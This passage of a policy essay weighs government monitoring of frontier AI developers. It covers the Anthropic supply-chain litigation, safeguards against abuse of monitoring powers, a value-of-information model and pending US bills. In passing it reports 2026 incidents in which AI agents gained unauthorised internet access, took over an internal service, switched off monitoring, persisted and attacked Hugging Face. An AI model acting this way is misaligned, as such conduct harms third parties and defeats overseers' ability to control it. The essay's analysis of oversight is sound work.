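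In August, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them and had denied it a hearing. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access models the military was already using, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable AI model. She also thought it inconsistent to call the company a saboteur while continuing to negotiate a contract with it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could ban defence contractors from all business with Anthropic.

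The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in September, by two votes to one, under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority held that shaping each new version of Claude through training could count as manipulation even without a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

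Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws, but the judges also drew different conclusions from much the same events about why the Pentagon acted. As Judge Karen Henderson pointed out in her dissent, the majority's reading is very broad, since every developer trains its models, and a rival that refused the same contract term could receive the same label. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

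The dispute matters for monitoring partly because Emil Michael, whose four-page memorandum justified the designation, is now designing the government's early-warning system for AI incidents. His memorandum used the executive's question about a military operation as evidence that Anthropic was unreliable. Developers aware of this may be less frank in their warnings. A law could reduce this risk by barring officials from using safety reports when deciding whether to award or cancel contracts.

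### Whether monitoring concentrates power

Monitoring is meant to stop a small group from gaining dangerous power through AI. Critics reply that it could give the same power to the state, or to a faction within it. Officials who test a model before release learn what it can do before the public does. If they can also delay the release, they can keep the model for themselves and chosen partners, and favour companies that cooperate.

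In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. He expects officials to realise that they could act once the NSA sees each model first and has up to four weeks with it. They might start by prolonging a test instead of openly blocking a release. As more information became classified, the intelligence agencies could argue that only they knew enough to make policy, and few outsiders could check that claim. Ball worries that a few already powerful groups would end up using the best models out of public view.

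The reply is that unwatched companies pose the same danger. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to relying on "the discretion of a small number of executives" for decisions that affect everyone. Nobody elected those executives, and the coup argument described earlier begins with one of them giving secret orders to AI systems. Hatheway thinks a review run by intelligence agencies and influenced by the industry would be no better. She prefers a network of independent research institutes that would have stable funding and publish their results.

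The government used existing trade and procurement laws for both actions against Anthropic. It did not need a compulsory power to monitor the company, so refusing to create inspectors would not have protected it. The critics are right that monitoring could make such actions easier, by showing officials which model to target and when. The risk is greatest when one agency has exclusive access and the public doesn't know what it is doing. Unlike a company, a state has an army and prisons, but people can more easily challenge its actions in court or at an election if they know about them.

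### Secrecy and safeguards

The public knows little about how the government's main voluntary scheme works. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the framework under Executive Order 14409 secret. About 100 organisations have had early access to restricted models, but the government has not published how it chose them. Ball wrote in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved.

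Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test for cyberweapons could teach attackers what to try, and a developer could train its model to pass. De Mooy accepts that technical details should stay classified, but notes that export rules have long included public measures, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The safeguards below, most of them from her essay, would do something similar for AI.

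| Safeguard | What it prevents | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds for review | Officials deciding case by case which company to examine | Developers may design models to stay just below them |
| A time limit, after which the developer may release the model | Endless delay without a formal refusal | A dangerous model could go out because testers were slow |
| Written reasons | Orders based on rumour, rivalry or a grudge | Officials may classify the part that matters |
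| Appeal to a different authority | One agency judging its own mistakes | A slow appeal is worth little while a product is off the market |
| Regular reports to the legislature | Powers growing without lawmakers noticing | Lawmakers may ignore them |
| An expiry date | Emergency powers becoming permanent | Lawmakers may renew them by habit |
| Civilian and intelligence agencies sharing the work | One agency controlling all the information | Agencies may fail to pass on warnings |

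De Mooy would let officials continue restricting a dangerous model after the deadline if they name the law that allows it and explain why. Each review would end in one of a few set results, such as release with conditions or a limited delay for more evidence. In June, this would have forced the Commerce Department to give its reasons and let Anthropic show that other models could do the same thing. Anthropic might have got Fable back sooner, or the public might have learned of a danger it still doesn't know about.

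She would also require the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the scheme back to lawmakers. This is stricter than an ordinary expiry date, which has not ended Japan's surveillance of Aum Shinrikyo.

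Leicht focuses on dividing the work among different bodies. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved so that Congress can still oversee them, and he wants Congress to pass a basic law soon instead of waiting for a crisis. He also favours strong outside evaluators, so that intelligence agencies can't claim to be the only experts. He likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't regulate airlines. Such an agency could find out why a developer's model escaped but couldn't block the company's next product.

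Safeguards also have to work in an emergency. The 2018 supply-chain law normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government excludes a supplier. The Pentagon skipped this step by claiming urgency, and heard Anthropic's objections afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court accepted the need for speed, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The court also held that any error was harmless, since Anthropic's later response had not changed Hegseth's mind. On that reasoning, an agency could ignore a company's objections and then cite its unchanged decision as proof that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. A monitoring law could avoid this by making an urgent order lapse after, say, ten days unless someone outside the agency had heard the company and confirmed the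 order.

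## How much evidence monitoring should require, and how the proposals fare

Before creating a monitoring power, a legislature has to decide how much evidence of danger it needs. Some people would act only on demonstrated harm, and others would act before harm can be demonstrated. A third group thinks the government should first collect the evidence.

### Demonstrated risk and precaution

The most sceptical standard requires evidence of marginal risk, the danger a technology adds beyond what existing means allow. A chatbot that gives instructions available in any library poses little marginal risk. The biology trial described earlier tested for marginal risk by comparing people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

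This standard stops lawmakers from blaming AI for dangers that already existed. It is hard to apply to misuse, because it requires estimating what the attacker would have done without the model. It is much easier to apply to accidents. If OpenAI had not been running its tests in July, none of those agents would have attacked Hugging Face. In practice, developers hold most of the evidence, so a government that waits for proof may be waiting for the companies to supply it.

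Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that AI companies largely choose which risks to study and what to publish. The tobacco and fossil fuel cases show that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that every such demand is an abuse.

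Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under its mild form, set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger form forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills close to this stronger form. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bills would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

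The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong precaution gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk. A pause might delay medicines or help a foreign rival, and a monitoring agency might abuse its power. The objection is much weaker against the mild form of precaution, which already requires that measures be worth their cost.

### Collecting evidence first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for stronger evidence, the harm may come first. The report recommends no particular policy.

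One way to ease the dilemma is to make better evidence an aim of policy. Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They propose encouraging testing before release, requiring more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring harms after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that collecting evidence must be the first objective of regulation. They list 15 goals that would serve this objective, including registration of models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

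In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, and would instead make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong. But they too want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal, partly by monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

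People with such different forecasts agree on this, which is a good argument for modest monitoring. They agree less about access to a developer's internal work, since someone who expects most of the harm to appear after release has less reason to want that access. The evidence dilemma still applies in part to monitoring, because a government can also create an inspectorate too early, have it measure the wrong things and then find it hard to close.

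### What a monitor is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the expected outcome of a decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's work contains a hazard that would cost society $100 billion, and that a full remedy, such as halting the work, costs $10 billion. Doing nothing costs $5 billion on average (5% of $100 billion), which is less than the remedy, so a government that wants the lowest expected cost does nothing.

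If we add a monitor that catches 80% of real hazards but raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, there is a 4% chance of a true alarm (80% of 5%), a 9.5% chance of a false one (10% of 95%) and a 1% chance of a missed hazard. After an alarm, the chance of a hazard is 4 in 13.5, or about 30%. Ignoring the alarm would lead to an average loss of about 30, compared with 10 for the remedy, so the remedy is worthwhile.

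With the monitor, the government pays for the remedy 13.5% of the time, which costs 1.35 on average, and missed hazards add an average loss of 1. The total is 2.35, compared with 5 without the monitor, so the monitor is worth up to 2.65.

If the monitor catches only 20% of hazards, true alarms fall to 1% and false ones stay at 9.5%. The chance of a hazard after an alarm is then about 9.5%, and the average loss from ignoring the alarm is 9.5, which is less than the loss from applying the remedy. The government would do nothing whether or not the alarm sounded, so even a free monitor would have no value.

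| Monitor | Share of hazards caught | False alarm rate | Average cost | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 | – |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| Weak but careful | 20% | 5% | 4.58 | 0.42 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 4.5 |

In general, let *p* be the chance of a hazard, *L* the loss, *R* the cost of the remedy, *s* the share of hazards the monitor catches and *f* its false alarm rate. If the government would otherwise do nothing, the monitor is worth

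*p* × *s* × (*L* − *R*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*

or zero if that is negative. In the example, a monitor with a 10% false alarm rate has to catch about 21% of hazards before it is worth anything.

The result also depends on how likely the hazard seemed beforehand. With the good monitor, someone who puts the chance below about 1.4% would ignore an alarm, and someone who puts it above a third would apply the remedy even after an all-clear, so the monitor is of no use to either. Monitoring is most useful to a government that is unsure, which may be why firm sceptics and people who want a pause often show little interest in it.

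If the remedy cost 1 instead of 10, the government should apply it everywhere without waiting for an alarm. So when a safeguard is cheap, the law should require it, and inspectors should check that developers have it.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes someone acts on every alarm. If officials ignored half of them, the good monitor would be worth half as much. On 27 June, OpenAI staff looked into a security alert and let the test continue.

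It also leaves out the chance that the monitoring agency abuses its power. Suppose that chance is 2% and the abuse causes harm valued at 50. The expected harm is then 1, which reduces the monitor's value to 1.65 before subtracting the inspectors' pay. If the chance is a little over 5%, the expected harm cancels the whole benefit. Nobody can measure the chance of abuse any better than the chance of a catastrophe, but a government that includes a guess for one and omits the other biases its estimate. Safeguards such as published reasons and a right of appeal are partly a way to reduce the expected harm from abuse.

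Developers will also change their behaviour in response to monitoring. They may take more care, which would make the monitor worth more than the formula implies, or they may stop writing things down. The two kinds of error also harm different people, since a false alarm hurts the company and its customers, while a missed hazard may hurt someone in another country.

The example is still useful for judging legislation because it suggests asking how much monitoring under a bill would detect, whether anyone could act on the result, and how much harm it would do if officials misused the power.

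### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four other members on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and targets catastrophic risk, which it defines by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

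The duties increase with the developer's size over the previous three years:

| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report incidents; publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; summarise internal-use risk every three months |
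| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Have a licensed verifier assess whether the safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The audits apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending tests. A company that spent $12 billion on AI but sold almost nothing, perhaps because it kept its best models for its own research, would escape them. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the test, so this gap matters mainly for independent start-ups. Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the computing needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, Congress would have to pass a new law to reduce the thresholds.

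#### What it would have seen

The bill requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt. The bill's definition is much broader than California's, and the July attack would almost certainly meet it if the models involved were above the computing threshold.

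The bill might also have covered the earlier warnings. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Agents took over an internal service on 5 July, and a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in began. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI might have decided that neither event qualified. It also sets no deadline for officials to read a report.

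Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have heard about the Medicare case within three days of OpenAI discovering it in August. But the bill does not require the department or the developer to tell the victim. The simplest improvement would be to add a duty to notify affected organisations, including foreign ones.

The verifiers could find things that no one had reported. The bill entitles them to access the records, systems and staff they reasonably need, and they would examine internal use as well as released models. Their rights would be much firmer than Apollo's at OpenAI, and someone with those rights could have connected the May and July warnings. The government would see the verifier's full report and supporting material, but would have no right to test a model itself.

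#### Cost and checks

A developer that breaks these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. A very large developer spends an average of at least $9 million a day on AI, so the fine is noticeable but bearable. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license verifiers, but authorises no money for the work beyond a fee to cover registration.

Each developer would choose its own verifier, which resembles the arrangement that let American banks pick a lenient regulator. The bill partly offsets this by requiring that a verifier lose its licence if the models it assessed turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer ignored it. That gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing. But nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that caused death or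 serious injury.

Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because the bill defines adequate safeguards that way. An auditor can check whether a company follows its rules, but weighing benefits such as new medicines against a small and unmeasured chance of disaster is a political judgement, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

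The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it.

This is better than what happened to Anthropic in June. The secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and inform Congress within three days. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to hold one, and the government would bear the burden of proof. But 45 days is half the three-month lead during which, according to Ball, developers recover much of a model's cost. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if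 the disaster is not close.

The bill's evidence requirement has another flaw. Before making a final order, the secretary must apply any relevant testing methods the department has published, so a secretary can avoid this step by publishing none. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish methods within a year.

Under the bill, no official, including the president, may use any other route to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented June's order, which was based on export law and foreign military use.

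#### Arguments for and against

Obernolte says the bill would protect Americans from catastrophe and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill as flexible because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom also supports the bill, but it promotes the verifier model and so has an interest in its success. In CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, a spokesperson says OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

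The main objection is that the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. That would probably displace much of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audits. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, defends uniform standards over a fifty-state patchwork in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. State attorneys general could receive reports and enforce the federal rules, but states could no longer try stricter ones, and the ban has no expiry date.

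The federal protections would also take effect late. If the bill became law in mid-June 2027, rules for verifiers would be due that December, and very large developers would then have at least a year to hire one. Their deadline would be the end of 2028 at the earliest, well after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated researcher. The state laws would lose their force much sooner unless Congress kept them in effect until the federal duties began.

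### The draft Great American AI Act

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June.

The draft would require audits every six months at developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it would cover smaller developers than the later bill's verifiers would. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, ten times its present budget. It also contains a section protecting whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. That omission was probably a mistake, because much of the useful evidence comes from staff.

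In other ways the draft is weaker. It allows 15 days to report an incident, so a report on the 5 July takeover would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It gives officials no emergency power to halt a model. Another clause bars governments from using information a company gives to CAISI to regulate the activity it describes. This conflicts with a provision in the same section that lets CAISI refer audit findings for enforcement. If the restriction prevailed, officials could learn of a danger and be unable to act on it.

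*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the labour federation AFL-CIO criticised its three-year ban on state laws about AI development. The leaders of a House Democratic commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little. Industry critics quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing rules.

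Opposition to overriding state law predates the June draft. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, and a second attempt failed later. The June draft's ban was shorter and would expire after three years, along with the draft's own reporting and audit duties.

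### A law on incident reports alone

Incident reporting, the duty that gives the AI Incident Reporting Act its name, has the most direct evidence behind it, above all the Medicare case. In 2024, Congress considered a cautious bill with a similar name, which would have had the government's standards institute add AI flaws to its database of software vulnerabilities and study whether voluntary reporting was needed.

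A reporting law would add little burden for developers, because they already investigate serious incidents, and it would intrude on customers only if reports contained their data. Like all self-reporting, it would miss whatever the developer overlooked. The law should cover incidents in which a developer loses control of a model but no one is injured, as the FRONTIER Act does, and it should apply to models in internal testing. Developers should have to notify victims and should be able to correct an early report without penalty.

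Such a law might reduce the number of incidents as well as the delay, because developers that have to report near misses have more reason to look into their causes. But it could also discourage some developers from looking for near misses. To counter this, Congress could penalise developers that fail to keep adequate records and let an agency audit a sample of those records.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

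Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

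The bill targets use by hostile actors as well as loss of control and scheming. The UK AISI results support the idea of government testing, and the Energy Department already holds classified knowledge about nuclear weapons.

It fits the incidents of 2026 less well. Its penalties depend on a model's release, as Kwon and Casper found, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Officials might have found the same persistence by testing a related model, but only after the attack. If Congress extended the duty to internal use, this would become the strongest testing power among the proposals.

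The bill would also be the most intrusive proposal. Giving the government a copy of the weights would create another copy for a foreign state to steal, even though officials could test most models on the developer's own computers. Opponents can reasonably describe the bill as a form of licensing, since a company may not release a covered model outside the programme. Supporters can answer that the programme tests models without requiring them to pass. The bill also requires officials to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. That provision is unnecessary for a testing programme and would make developers more wary of cooperating.

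### Resident government inspectors

None of these bills would station government inspectors inside a developer. A plan to do so could copy the nuclear rules described earlier, giving inspectors the same access as employees and a fixed term at each site. The evidence for such a plan is the series of missed connections at OpenAI between May and July, along with the agents that switched off monitoring. The inspectors themselves would cost about $20 million a year for ten developers, according to the earlier estimate.

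But Congress would probably add inspectors to a reporting law, so they should be judged by what they add to it. Suppose that in the earlier example a reporting duty alone caught 50% of hazards with a 5% false alarm rate, which would make it worth 1.78. If adding inspectors raised those figures to 80% and 10%, the whole system would be worth 2.65, so the inspectors would contribute only 0.87. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any second layer of monitoring. Inspectors add less if reporting already works well, and much more if developers hide hazards or fail to notice them.

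Nobody knows which is true of frontier developers. A government could find out by sending inspectors to a few companies for a year and counting the serious problems they found that had not already appeared in reports. The trial would need a legal limit on what inspectors may read and a ban on using their findings in contract disputes. The present administration's treatment of Anthropic is a good reason to set these limits before inspections begin.

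### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Evidence for it | Would it have seen the 2026 incidents? | Main cost | Main check on officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Strong for reporting and internal audits, weaker for the emergency power | Probably, if developers or verifiers recognised the warnings | State laws displaced; orders of up to 45 days without ordinary court review | Written reasons, hearings, notice to Congress |
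| Draft Great American AI Act | Strong for audits and funding | Probably, but reports could come after the harm | State laws displaced for three years | Three-year expiry |
| Incident reporting alone | Strong | Those the developer noticed | Small | Officials receive reports but need not gain other powers |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Good for testing, weak for holding weights | Mostly not, since penalties depend on release | Security of weights; delayed releases | Seven-year expiry |
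| Resident inspectors | Suggestive | Perhaps the connections between warnings | Scarce staff; intrusion on the company | None yet, because no bill sets the terms |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Weak for a general halt | It would have prevented some by stopping the work | Very large | Would depend on the review process |

A reporting duty and audits of internal use are the strongest proposals, because both respond to failures that have already happened. Emergency powers and a pause need much more evidence, because a mistake would do more harm.

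### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and referral to two committees, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

They will do so in a very different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. President Trump has rejected binding rules, so a bill may need enough votes to override a veto.

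Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The changes would answer the strongest objection to the bill and cover an important kind of internal use. But a single national standard is much of what Republicans and companies gain from the bill, and without it Trahan may lose the votes she needs to override a veto. A compromise might let stricter state laws stand until federal audits are running. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) warned in July that passing a strong version would be hard in a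 Congress driven by money and Trump.

Narrower measures have a better chance of becoming law. Wiblin, who favours much stronger regulation, thinks whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress might attract enough Republicans to override a veto. Clayton's task force has considered mandatory reports, so the White House might not resist them. Congress could also fund CAISI through a spending or defence bill, which is harder for a president to veto. Funding CAISI may be the most useful step available, because every other proposal depends on officials who understand the information they receive.

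The new majority can also gather information without passing a law. From January, its committees can subpoena developers' records and question executives under oath. Wiblin suggests asking which models the companies are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing test results. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety also plans to assess serious incidents as they happen. Hearings can reveal a lot about past events, but they are a poor way to follow a training run week by week, and members may prefer confrontation to careful questions.

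Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain under divided government. Another serious incident could change that quickly. Wiblin expects it would make voters and legislators much more willing to restrict AI companies, and urges people to draft good legislation beforehand. His advice applies equally to limits on monitoring, because lawmakers are least likely to write them carefully in the week after a disaster.
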